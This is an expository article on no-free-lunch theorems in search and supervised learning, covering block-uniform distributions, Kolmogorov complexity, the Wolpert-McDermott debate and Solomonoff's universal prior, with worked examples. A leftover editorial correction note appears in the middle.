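# Free lunches under non-uniform problem distributions: learning, optimisation and self-play

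## What no-free-lunch theorems say and what counts as a free lunch

No-free-lunch theorems in machine learning and mathematical optimisation show that all methods have the same average performance if every possible problem counts equally. An elaborate method then does no better on average than choosing at random. Wolpert (1996) proved one of the two best-known theorems, about learning from examples, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the other, about optimisation (the search for an input with the highest or lowest value), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Wolpert credits the name to the computer scientist David Haussler.

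Debate over the no-free-lunch theorems is mostly about whether their assumption that all problems are weighted equally is relevant to the problems people want to solve. Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics, which is essentially a counting argument.

### The search theorem

A target function is the unknown mapping that a method has to optimise or learn. It gives each input in a finite set $X$ a value in a finite set $Y$. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give drug design as an example: each input is a mix of chemicals, its value is the chance of recovery, and measuring that value takes an expensive experiment. Requiring finite sets is a mild restriction, since a digital computer stores every number in a limited number of bits.

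A search algorithm is a rule that uses the inputs tried so far and their values to pick the next one. It has no other access to the target function, so it cannot use a formula or a gradient. Examples include simulated annealing, genetic algorithms and hill climbing, which keeps moving to the best neighbouring input. A performance measure turns the values from a run into a score, such as the best value so far or the number of evaluations needed to reach the maximum. A problem distribution gives each possible target function a probability. There are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible functions, and the uniform distribution gives them all the same probability.

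Wolpert and Macready's theorem covers algorithms that never visit the same input twice. For any two such algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, any number $m$ of evaluations and any sequence $d$ of $m$ values,

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the algorithm's first $m$ evaluations of $f$ return exactly the values $d$, in that order. (McDermott's (2019) guide to common misreadings of the theorem, *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, describes $P$ as a performance measure, which makes the equation harder to follow.) If an algorithm is deterministic, this probability is always 0 or 1, and its side of the equation counts the functions on which it produces $d$.

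An example with three inputs shows why the two counts agree. The inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and each has a value of 0 or 1, so there are eight target functions. An algorithm called Sweep always evaluates inputs 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Another, called Branch, starts at input 2. If the value is 1, it evaluates input 1 and then input 3; if the value is 0, it evaluates input 3 and then input 1. The table lists each function's values at inputs 1, 2 and 3, and the number of evaluations each algorithm needs to reach the function's highest value.

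| Target function | Values Sweep obtains | Evaluations to maximum | Values Branch obtains | Evaluations to maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 1 | 000 | 1 |
| 001 | 001 | 3 | 010 | 2 |
| 010 | 010 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 | 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 001 | 3 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

The columns of values for Sweep and Branch each contain all eight sequences exactly once, in different orders. Any score that depends only on the sequence must therefore have the same total for both. For example, the evaluation counts total twelve for each, or 1.5 per function.

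Two algorithms alone would not show that the result holds whichever algorithms are chosen, so a general argument is needed.

[Correction: the paragraph just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The text continues here.]

The argument works for any algorithm that never repeats an input. For example, to produce the sequence of values 0, 1, 1, the target function must have the value 0 at the algorithm's first input, which is always the same because the algorithm has no data yet. That value determines the second input, where the function must have the value 1, and the two values together determine the third, where it must also have the value 1. Only one function meets these conditions. The same reasoning applies to any other sequence, so each of the eight sequences comes from exactly one of the eight functions.

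On a larger input set, suppose the run stops after $m$ evaluations. The other $|X|-m$ inputs can have any values, so every sequence of $m$ values comes from exactly $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions. This number is the same for every algorithm, which proves the theorem. Wolpert and Macready prove it by induction, one evaluation at a time, but they also rely on the fact that when all functions count equally, the values already obtained carry no information about the rest.

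The result also holds for randomised algorithms, because a randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. Random search therefore has the same average performance as every other algorithm, and so does hill descending, even when the goal is to find the maximum. An algorithm that does better than random search on some functions must do worse on the others by the same total amount.

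The two algorithms must use the same total number of evaluations across all the functions, but one can be faster on more functions than the other. In the table, Branch is faster on three functions (001, 010 and 011), by one evaluation each. Sweep is faster on only two, but on 100 it leads by two evaluations, which Branch never does. Wolpert and Macready call this kind of asymmetry a "head-to-head" minimax distinction, and it can exist between algorithms with identical averages.

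The counting argument depends on the ban on revisits. An algorithm that evaluated input 1 twice in a row would get the same value both times, so it could never produce a sequence that starts 0, 1. Many real programs do revisit inputs, and they can do systematically worse than random search as a result. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, since any program can avoid repeats by keeping a record. They also ignore running time and exclude techniques such as branch and bound, which use the objective values of partial solutions.

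### The learning theorem

In supervised learning, the method is given a training set of inputs with their correct labels, rather than choosing the inputs itself, and has to predict the labels of other inputs. Wolpert showed that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions on which the first has the lower expected error on unseen inputs as there are on which the second does. Error here means zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

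The restriction to unseen inputs serves the same purpose as the ban on revisits. A lookup table can reproduce the training labels perfectly, so including them in the score would reward memorisation.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a short counting proof for noise-free labels. Suppose there are $n$ inputs and $k$ possible labels, and the training set covers $m$ of the inputs. Each of the remaining $n-m$ inputs can have any of the $k$ labels, so $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data. If we fix the label of one unseen input, $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions remain, whichever label we choose. Each label is therefore equally common among the functions that fit, and any prediction for that input is right for exactly one in $k$ of them. Under the uniform distribution, the expected error on unseen inputs is $1-1/k$ for every method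 and every training set.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. After someone has tasted six kinds, the other two could still be labelled tasty or not in four ways. Whatever that person predicts for them, both predictions are right under one labelling, exactly one is right under two labellings, and both are wrong under the fourth.

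Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms, holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest and keeps the candidate with the fewest errors on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most errors. Both are rules that turn data into predictions, so the theorem applies to both and their average errors are equal. Anti-cross-validation must therefore do better on some functions. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, admits that such functions are difficult to construct and that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would not prefer cross-validation.

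Ebtekar and colleagues also have an example that shows how much the data leave open. Take functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same 19 numbers, and suppose that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. What is $f(0)$? Most people would say 0, on the guess that $f(x)=x$. But $19^{16}$ functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly $19^{15}$ of them, about 15 quintillion, go with each possible answer. One of the rivals is

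$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19},$$

where "mod 19" means taking the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at all three observed points, so $f_2$ fits perfectly, and it gives $f_2(0)=9$.

The number of functions in a class does not by itself justify preferring a straight line to $f_2$. There are 130,321 cubics of this kind (counting those with a zero leading coefficient) and only 361 straight lines, so it is no surprise that some cubic fits. Learning theory gives some support to favouring the smaller class, because a method that chooses from a small class of functions will usually do about as well on new data as on its training data. But $f_2$ also belongs to a class of just 361 functions, the cubics that begin with $x^3-4x^2$. That class looks more contrived than the straight lines, but its size cannot be the reason, and it is the class that works if the true function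 is $f_2$.

Further testing does not help someone who starts with no preference among functions. Suppose a researcher draws functions at random from those that fit the training data until one also passes a test on some held-out inputs. That function is right on the held-out inputs because the researcher selected it for that, but it is as random as before on all remaining inputs.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some predictions about unseen cases to others that fit the data equally well. The preference for $f(x)=x$ is an inductive bias, and it did not come from the three observations.

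Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that averaging uniformly over all functions amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under the uniform distribution, the next label is equally likely to be any of the $k$ possibilities, however many examples have come before, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly. Wolpert replies in the 2020 chapter that the uniform distribution is meant as a tool for proving other results, not as a belief about the world.

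Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse a weaker conclusion that the objection does not affect. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it fails and another such learner succeeds. This conclusion does not depend on a distribution over problems. If a learner's error averages $1-1/k$ over all functions, its error must be at least that high on some function. Another learner that ignores the data and always outputs that function makes no mistakes there. This second learner is trivial, but it is enough to show that every learner that works from data alone has an inductive bias, and that the bias will sometimes be wrong.

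### What a free lunch is relative to

Everitt and colleagues make the idea of a free lunch precise for search. Write $P(f)$ for the probability of a target function and $M(a,f)$ for the score of algorithm $a$ on it. The expected performance of $a$ is then

$$M^P(a) = \sum_f P(f)\,M(a,f).$$

There is no free lunch for $P$ and $M$ if this number is the same for all algorithms. If it differs between two algorithms, there is a free lunch, and the difference is the size of the free lunch. Changing either the distribution or the performance measure can create or remove a free lunch.

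Sweep and Branch show the effect of the distribution. Suppose the target function is 100 or 010, with probability one half each. Sweep needs one evaluation in the first case and two in the second, an average of 1.5. Branch needs three and one, an average of 2. Sweep now has a free lunch of half an evaluation. But score the two by the first value they obtain, and each averages one half, so the difference between them disappears. (It does not disappear for everyone: an algorithm that starts at input 3 scores 0.)

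A non-uniform distribution does not always produce a free lunch. If the target function is 100, 010 or 001 with equal probability, every algorithm needs two evaluations on average to find the 1. Shuffling the inputs of any of these functions gives an equally probable function. All algorithms perform equally under every performance measure if and only if the distribution has this kind of symmetry.

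In learning, the choice of loss function can create a free lunch even under the uniform distribution. Suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2 and the loss is the squared error. A learner that always predicts 1 has losses of 1, 0 and 1 on the three equally likely labels, an average of 2/3. A learner that always predicts 0 has losses of 0, 1 and 4, an average of 5/3. An early working paper by Wolpert noted that quadratic loss allows such differences. The advantage doesn't come from learning, though, because predicting 1 gives a lower average loss than predicting 0 whatever the training data were.

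Zero-one loss rules this out because every prediction has the same set of possible losses, 0 for one label and 1 for all the others. Wolpert calls a loss function with this property homogeneous. The philosopher Schurz, in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, thinks this requirement is arguably too strong. The search theorem doesn't need it, because it fixes how often each whole sequence of values occurs and covers only scores that depend on that sequence alone.

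### Why almost all functions are incompressible

The uniform distribution treats all functions alike, but the functions themselves are mostly of one sort. Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed reference machine. Compare two strings of 32 digits:

- 01010101010101010101010101010101
- 11010001011100100011011110100100

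The first string is "01" written sixteen times, and a one-line program could still print it if the pattern continued for a million digits. The second has no obvious pattern. If coin tosses extended it to a million digits, the shortest program that prints the result would almost certainly be about a million bits long, because it would have to contain more or less the whole string. Such a string is called incompressible, or random. The choice of reference machine changes these lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates from one machine's language to the other's, so it hardly matters for long strings.

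Most strings resemble the second one, which can again be proved by counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. Compressing a string by more than ten bits requires a program of at most $n-11$ bits, and there are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ such programs. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty.

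A target function on a finite set can be written as a string by listing its values in order. If the values are 0 and 1, the string has one bit per input. A function in the 19-point example takes about 81 bits, and fewer than one in 800,000 of those functions has a program of 60 bits or less. This holds on any reference machine, though which functions have such short programs depends on the machine.

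A uniform average over target functions is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Everitt and colleagues give this as one reason optimisation is so hard under the uniform distribution. They propose using a universal prior instead, which gives more weight to functions with short programs.

However, noise cannot be the whole explanation. A needle-in-a-haystack function is 0 everywhere except at one point, where it is 1. On a million inputs, a program for such a function needs only about 20 bits for the needle's position, plus a fixed amount of code, so every such function is highly compressible. Yet if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every search algorithm that avoids repeats needs 500,000.5 evaluations on average to find it.

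## Which non-uniform distributions allow a free lunch

Real problems do not follow a uniform distribution, as people often point out in reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, but this alone is not enough for a free lunch. In the needle example, all the probability falls on a million of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ functions with values 0 and 1, and search algorithms still perform equally. A free lunch is possible only if shuffling the inputs would change the distribution.

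### Sets closed under permutation

In the simplest case, the target function is equally likely to be any member of a set $F$. This set is closed under permutation if shuffling the inputs of any function in $F$ always gives a function in $F$. If we write a function on three inputs as its three values, the set {100, 010, 001} is closed, but {100, 010} is not, because moving the 1 to input 3 gives 001. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length* (2001) that all algorithms perform equally on $F$ under every performance measure if and only if $F$ is closed under permutation.

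The proof uses a function's histogram, which records how many inputs the function maps to each value. Shuffling the inputs never changes the histogram, and any two functions with the same histogram are shuffles of each other. A set closed under shuffling therefore contains either all the functions with a given histogram or none of them.

*Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (Rowe, Vose and Wright, 2009) gives a proof that extends to infinite sets, but the finite case is short. Suppose every algorithm runs until it has evaluated all the inputs. By the counting argument for the original theorem, an algorithm then produces each possible sequence of values on exactly one function. Suppose algorithm $a$ produces the sequence $s$ on a function $f$ in $F$, and algorithm $b$ produces $s$ on a function $h$. Both runs covered every input, so $f$ and $h$ have the same histogram, and $h$ is a shuffle of $f$.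 If $F$ is closed, it contains $h$ too. The same argument works with $a$ and $b$ exchanged, so both algorithms produce the same set of sequences on $F$. Any score based on the sequences therefore has the same average over $F$ for both. This also holds for runs that stop early, since each is the beginning of a full run.

The set {100, 010}, which is not closed, illustrates the other direction. Sweep evaluates inputs 1, 2 and 3 in that order, so it obtains the values 0, 1, 0 on the function 010. An algorithm that uses the order 1, 3, 2 obtains 0, 1, 0 only on 001, which is not in the set. Suppose the performance measure gives one point for the sequence 0, 1, 0 and nothing for any other. Sweep then scores one half on average, and the other algorithm scores 0. The same construction works whenever a set lacks a shuffle of one of its functions.

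### Block-uniform distributions

Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, extended the result to functions with unequal probabilities. Write $B_h$ for the block of all functions with histogram $h$. All algorithms perform equally under every performance measure if and only if, for every histogram $h$,

$$f, g \in B_h \;\Rightarrow\; P(f) = P(g).$$

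A distribution that meets this condition is block-uniform. Functions in the same block must have the same probability, but probabilities can differ between blocks by any amount. With three inputs and two values, there are four blocks, containing the functions with zero, one, two and three 1s. Suppose 000 has probability 0.5, each function with a single 1 has 0.1, and the remaining four functions have 0.05 each. There is still no free lunch, even though some functions are ten times as likely as others.

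The proof splits the expected score into one sum per block. Within a block, $P(f)$ is constant and factors out of the sum. Because the block is closed under permutation, the remaining sum is the same for all algorithms. Conversely, suppose two functions $f$ and $g$ in the same block have different probabilities. Then there are two algorithms with fixed evaluation orders such that the first produces some sequence $s$ on $f$ and the second produces the same $s$ on $g$. If the performance measure is 1 for $s$ and 0 otherwise, their expected scores are $P(f)$ and $P(g)$, which differ.

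Several researchers, including Matthew Streeter and Thomas English, found this theorem independently at about the same time. Rowe and colleagues point out that one direction already followed from work published in 1995 and 2000, though the researchers involved seem not to have noticed. English had also shown earlier that algorithms tie when the values at different inputs are independent and identically distributed. That condition is stricter than necessary. With a single needle, for example, a 1 at one input means all the others are 0, so the values are not independent.

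Block uniformity therefore allows values to carry information about each other, provided they carry the same information about every input not yet tried. It rules out a free lunch in search, but not in supervised learning. In an extreme case, the function is 000 or 111 with probability one half each. A single evaluation reveals the whole function but doesn't help a search algorithm, because every order of evaluation gives the same values. In supervised learning, however, after one example, copying its label is always right and predicting the opposite is always wrong.

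### Alignment between algorithm and distribution

In another example, exactly one of three inputs has the value 1, the other two have the value 0, and performance is the number of evaluations needed to find the 1. Every evaluation before that returns 0, so each algorithm amounts to a fixed order for checking the inputs. As before, if each input has probability 1/3 of having the value 1, every order needs two evaluations on average.

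This is a case of a general formula that Igel and Toussaint report. If $n$ of the $|X|$ inputs have the desired value, and all such functions are equally likely, the expected number of evaluations is

$$\frac{|X|+1}{n+1}.$$

This follows from listing the inputs in the order the algorithm would try them. The $n$ desired inputs divide the other $|X|-n$ into $n+1$ groups, which all have the same average size. To find a desired input, the algorithm must evaluate the whole first group and then one more input.

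Next, suppose the 1 is at input 1 with probability 1/2 and at inputs 2 and 3 with probability 1/4 each, so that the order in which an algorithm tries the inputs now matters.

| When the algorithm tries input 1 | Expected evaluations |
|---|---|
| First | $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot3 = 1.75$ |
| Second | $\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot3 = 2$ |
| Last | $\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac12\cdot3 = 2.25$ |

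Random search still needs 2 evaluations on average, because it is equally likely to reach the 1 at any step, wherever the 1 is. The best order needs a quarter of an evaluation less than that, and the worst order needs a quarter more.

Wolpert and Macready describe such calculations geometrically, as an inner product: multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. Wolpert gives the general formula. For a deterministic algorithm $a$ that makes $m$ evaluations, the probability of the score $\phi$ is

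$$P(\phi \mid a, m) = \sum_f P(f)\, D_\phi(f, a, m),$$

where $D_\phi(f,a,m)$ is 1 if $a$ scores $\phi$ on $f$ and 0 otherwise. One list, $P(f)$, describes the problems and does not depend on the algorithm. The other describes the algorithm's behaviour and does not depend on how likely each problem is. Expected scores work in the same way. In the example, the distribution is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The order 1, 2, 3 has the costs (1, 2, 3), which gives 1.75, and the reverse order has the costs (3, 2, 1), which gives 2.25. Wolpert and Macready say that an algorithm performs well when it is "aligned" with the distribution. Here that means having low costs where the probabilities are high.

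The inner product also limits how large a free lunch can be. Let $Q$ be any block-uniform distribution, and let $R$ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. Two algorithms $a$ and $b$ tie under $Q$, so only the difference between $P$ and $Q$ can separate them:

$$|M^P(a) - M^P(b)| \le R \sum_f |P(f) - Q(f)|.$$

In the example, $R$ is 2, and the sum is 1/3 when $Q$ gives each position the same probability. The bound is therefore 2/3 of an evaluation, and the actual gap between the best and worst orders is 1/2. Any free lunch under an almost block-uniform distribution must be small.

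### How often the condition holds

Block uniformity is a demanding condition. Every set closed under permutation is a union of blocks. With three inputs and two values there are four blocks, so there are $2^4-1=15$ non-empty closed sets, out of $2^8-1=255$ non-empty sets of functions. In general the number of blocks is

$$\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|},$$

and the closed sets soon become a negligible fraction of the total, as Igel and Toussaint (2001), in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, proved. With ten inputs and two values there are 2,047 of them, out of about $1.8\times10^{308}$ sets.

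A distribution over the eight functions on three inputs consists of eight probabilities that add up to 1, so seven of them can vary freely. A block-uniform distribution is determined by its four block totals, which also add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. A three-dimensional slice of a seven-dimensional space has no volume, just as a line has no area, so a distribution picked at random from the whole space has probability zero of being block-uniform. Igel and Toussaint call this scenario "general and realistic" and conclude that we should not expect the conditions for equality to hold.

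McDermott objects that it is unrealistic to assume a distribution drawn at random from all possible ones, because nobody picks real problems that way. Assuming a random draw would also make any particular set of applications vanishingly unlikely, as Whitley and Watson had already pointed out about the count of sets.

A further problem is that the measure-zero result shows that exact equality is fragile but does not establish how large the free lunches are. Distributions very close to block-uniform fill a region with positive volume, and by the bound above they allow only tiny free lunches, so the differences could be too small to matter.

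In most search spaces, some inputs count as neighbours, and Igel and Toussaint note that shuffling the inputs destroys this structure (unless all inputs are neighbours or none are). Suppose, for example, that a function's highest value never occurs right next to its lowest in some application. Some shuffle would put the two side by side, so the set of functions is not closed under shuffling.

McDermott gives an example from the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The example has six cities, and each input is a tour. The best tour, 1-2-3-4-5-6, has length 6 and the worst has length 32. There are six ways to swap two adjacent cities in the best tour, and each gives a tour of length 8. If we exchange the lengths of the best and worst tours and leave the others alone, no map of six cities could produce the resulting lengths.

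McDermott sets up seven simultaneous equations to show that no set of distances could produce the shuffled function, but simple addition is enough. Each of the six neighbouring tours keeps four of the six legs of 1-2-3-4-5-6, and each of those legs appears in four of the neighbours. If distances cannot be negative, the neighbours' total length must be at least four times the length of the original tour, or $4\times32=128$, but the shuffled function makes it only $6\times8=48$. The shuffled function is therefore not a travelling salesman problem, and the set of such problems on six cities is not closed under permutation. If all functions in that set are equally likely, some algorithm must beat another under some performance measure. The theorem does not identify the algorithm or the measure.

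### When only one performance measure counts

The proofs use a measure that rewards a single exact sequence, and nobody would use such a measure. Igel, in *No Free Lunch Theorems*, remarks that in practice people mostly compare a limited set of algorithms under one fixed measure. Algorithms then tie more often than the theorem suggests.

In *Optimization, block designs and No Free Lunch theorems*, Griffiths and Orponen (2005) studied performance measured by the highest value among the first $k$ evaluations. Everitt and colleagues report that all algorithms can perform equally well by this measure even on sets of functions that are not closed under permutation, and that the exact conditions for this are much more intricate.

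The Fano plane, a classic block design, shows how this can happen. Take seven inputs and seven equally likely functions, each with the value 1 at three inputs and 0 elsewhere. The 1s are at inputs 123 in one function, and at 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356 in the others. There are 35 functions with three 1s, so this set of seven is far from closed. But each input has a 1 in exactly three of the seven functions, and any two inputs have a 1 together in exactly one. Every algorithm therefore finds a 1 on its first evaluation with probability 3/7, and has found one after two evaluations with probability $(3+3-1)/7 = 5/7$. With a third evaluation, the choice of inputs matters. Inputs 1, 2 and 3 always include a 1, but inputs 1, 2 and 4 include none if the 1s are at 356. So there is a free lunch with a budget of three evaluations, but not with one or two.

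A fixed performance measure can also make a free lunch harder to exploit. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a distribution is not block-uniform, some algorithm with a fixed order of evaluation has a free lunch under some measure. The two algorithms in the proof of Igel and Toussaint's theorem use fixed orders. Under a particular measure, however, all fixed orders may perform equally well even though algorithms that react to the values they find differ in performance.

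For example, suppose the target function's values at inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 210, 021 or 102, with equal probability. The highest value is equally likely to be at each input, so any fixed order needs two evaluations on average to find it. An algorithm that starts at input 1 can use the value there to choose its next step. If the value is 2, it has finished; if the value is 0, the 2 is at input 2; and if the value is 1, the 2 is at input 3. This takes 5/3 evaluations on average. An algorithm that starts at input 1 but then always tries the wrong remaining input first needs 7/3.

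Two algorithms can tie under every measure even when the distribution is not block-uniform. On the functions 011 and 101, Sweep obtains the sequences 011 and 101 respectively. Branch, the algorithm from the earlier table that starts at input 2, obtains 101 on the first function and 011 on the second. If the two functions are equally likely, Sweep and Branch therefore tie under every measure, although the set lacks 110. An algorithm that starts at input 3 differs from both, since its first value is always 1. McDermott describes a more general theorem by Whitley and Rowe. For any group of algorithms and functions, there is a set containing those functions on which the algorithms tie, and this set can be much smaller than the smallest closed set.

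### Whether practitioners can ignore the theorems

Wolpert argues that we cannot choose an algorithm just from knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed. He supports this in the 2020 chapter by proving another no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over all problem distributions instead of all functions. Weighting every distribution equally favours no function, so each function's average probability is $1/|Y|^{|X|}$. An algorithm's expected performance is an inner product with the distribution, so its average over distributions equals its expected performance under the uniform distribution, which is the same for every algorithm.

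For example, suppose exactly one of three inputs has the value 1. Averaging over all possible probability distributions for its position gives each position a probability of 1/3, so every search order again needs two evaluations on average to find it. If one algorithm does better than another on some group of distributions, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

Wolpert's theorem, which gives equal weight to all distributions, is compatible with the measure-zero result. Almost every distribution allows a free lunch, but different distributions favour different algorithms, and the advantages cancel out in the average. The reasons for doubting a uniform distribution over functions also apply to this equal weighting. McDermott's objection to Igel and Toussaint, that nobody draws real distributions at random from all possible ones, applies equally to treating Wolpert's average as a description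 of practice. Wolpert's narrower point, that "not uniform" describes far too many distributions to favour any one algorithm, still holds.

McDermott, writing a year earlier in reply to a previous paper by Wolpert, argues that researchers can ignore the theorems in many common situations. One reason is that the theorems balance gains and losses only within a single search space. An algorithm that beats random search on travelling salesman problems with six cities must lose to it on other functions of the same tours. But nobody may want to optimise those functions, and the loss implies nothing about problems with seven cities, let alone problems of a different kind. The theorems are consistent with one existing algorithm beating random search on every real problem. McDermott doubts that any single algorithm is best on all of them, but bases this doubt on experimental evidence rather than the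 theorems.

The two sides also disagree about what users need to know. Wolpert and Macready hold that structure in a problem justifies choosing an algorithm only if the structure is known and the choice reflects it. McDermott replies that an algorithm's performance doesn't depend on what its user knows. The inner product supports McDermott, since neither list of numbers depends on anyone's knowledge. Algorithms can become aligned with real problems through trial and error, as researchers keep the ones that work and drop the others. McDermott quotes English: "Hammers contain information about the distribution of nail-driving problems".

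But Wolpert is mainly asking what justifies expecting good performance on the next problem. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's algorithms have usually done better so far. If all possible worlds count equally, that record is no reason to expect them to do better on new problems.

McDermott's answer is the anthropic principle, the idea that whatever we observe must be compatible with our existence as observers. Organisms survive only if their implicit predictions about their environment are mostly right, so we should expect to find ourselves in a world with regularities that algorithms can exploit. At most, this supports expecting some regularity. An airline could not use it to choose between Smith's and Jones's scheduling algorithms for its timetable, and McDermott does not suggest otherwise. Researchers who ignore the theorems still need evidence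 for any claim that an algorithm's results will carry over to new problems.

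## Learning under a universal prior

A learner can beat chance if its prior suits the problem, but knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose that prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some probability to every computable pattern, and more to patterns that short programs can generate. Over a long run of predictions, a learner with this prior does almost as well as any rival that has a short program. The guarantees are weaker when the learner gets a fixed training set and no feedback afterwards.

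### Building the prior from random programs

In Solomonoff's theory, a learner predicts a sequence of bits one at a time, giving a probability to each possible next bit before seeing which one occurs. Many other learning problems fit this format. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) expresses classification as a sequence of alternating inputs and labels, $x_1c_1x_2c_2\dots x_nc_nx_{n+1}$, where the task is to predict the next label, $c_{n+1}$.

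The prior uses a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. It reads the program one bit at a time, from left to right, and writes output bits that it can never erase. Now suppose that the program comes from coin tosses. A particular program of $\ell$ bits then turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The universal probability of a string $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

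$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $U(p)=x*$ means that program $p$ makes the machine $U$ write $x$, possibly followed by more bits. The sum covers only minimal programs, which no longer produce $x$ without their last bit. Otherwise it would count the same program again for every string of useless bits that could follow it.

If we generate a million-bit string by tossing a coin for each bit, every string has probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, which is the uniform distribution. If we instead toss coins to generate a program and then run it, a string of a million 1s has probability at least $2^{-50}$, assuming that some 50-bit program prints it. The probability of a typical patternless string barely increases, because the string is incompressible.

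Programs of the same length are equally likely to come up in the coin tosses. The preference for simplicity arises because more toss sequences begin with a given short program than with a given long one. Of the 100-bit strings the tosses could produce, $2^{50}$ begin with any given 50-bit program, and only one matches a given 100-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief.

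The same prior is also a weighted average of predictors. A predictor is a rule that gives probabilities to the next bit on the basis of the earlier ones. If we multiply the probabilities it gives to the bits of $x$, one after another, we get its probability $\nu(x)$ for the whole string. Sometimes the first few coin tosses happen to spell out the code of a predictor $\nu_i$, which can then use the remaining tosses as its own source of randomness. If the code has $\ell_i$ bits, this happens with probability $2^{-\ell_i}$. Therefore

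$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x), \qquad w_i = 2^{-\ell_i},$$

and the sum includes every computable predictor. Another common version uses the weights $2^{-K(\nu_i)}$, where $K(\nu_i)$ is the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two versions agree up to a constant factor.

To predict, the learner applies Bayes' rule. After the string $x$, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

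$$M(1\mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}.$$

(Some programs stop writing at some point, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1. Dividing both by their sum corrects this.)

Suppose there are only two predictors. One treats every bit as a fair coin toss and has weight $2^{-5}$. The other gives probability 1 to every bit being 1 and has weight $2^{-10}$. Each observed 1 halves the fair-coin predictor's weight and leaves the other's unchanged, so the weights are equal after five 1s. After fifteen, the all-ones predictor has 1,024 times the weight of the fair-coin predictor, and the mixture gives a 0 a probability of about one in 2,050. A single 0 would permanently eliminate the all-ones predictor. Solomonoff's prior does the same with infinitely many predictors, which is why no computer can calculate it exactly.

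### How much a rival can gain

A standard way to score such predictions is log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 0.9 gives 0.15 bits and 0.01 gives 6.6 bits. Because the probabilities along a sequence multiply, the losses add, and the total for a sequence $x$ is $-\log_2 \nu(x)$.

Every term in the mixture is non-negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

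$$M(x) \ge 2^{-\ell_i}\,\nu_i(x).$$

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this property dominance. Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu_i(x) + \ell_i.$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the competitor's. The mixture's regret, its excess loss over this competitor, is therefore at most the length of the competitor's program in bits. Young (2026) derives the same bound in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* and notes that the length of the shortest such program is the competitor's Kolmogorov complexity. A different reference machine changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits.

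A competitor with a 1,000-bit program can beat the mixture by at most 1,000 bits in total. Over a million predictions, that is at most 0.001 bits per prediction. Over 1,000 predictions, the bound allows a gap of one bit per prediction, which is no help because the fair-coin predictor never loses more than that.

The derivation assumes nothing about the source of the sequence, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses it. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all sequences of $n$ bits, every predictor has a total log loss of at least $n$ bits, and only the fair-coin predictor achieves exactly $n$. The mixture therefore cannot beat the fair-coin predictor on a uniform average. The bound still holds on a typical patternless sequence, but no competitor with a short program predicts such a sequence well, so a guarantee of doing nearly as well as those competitors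 is of little use.

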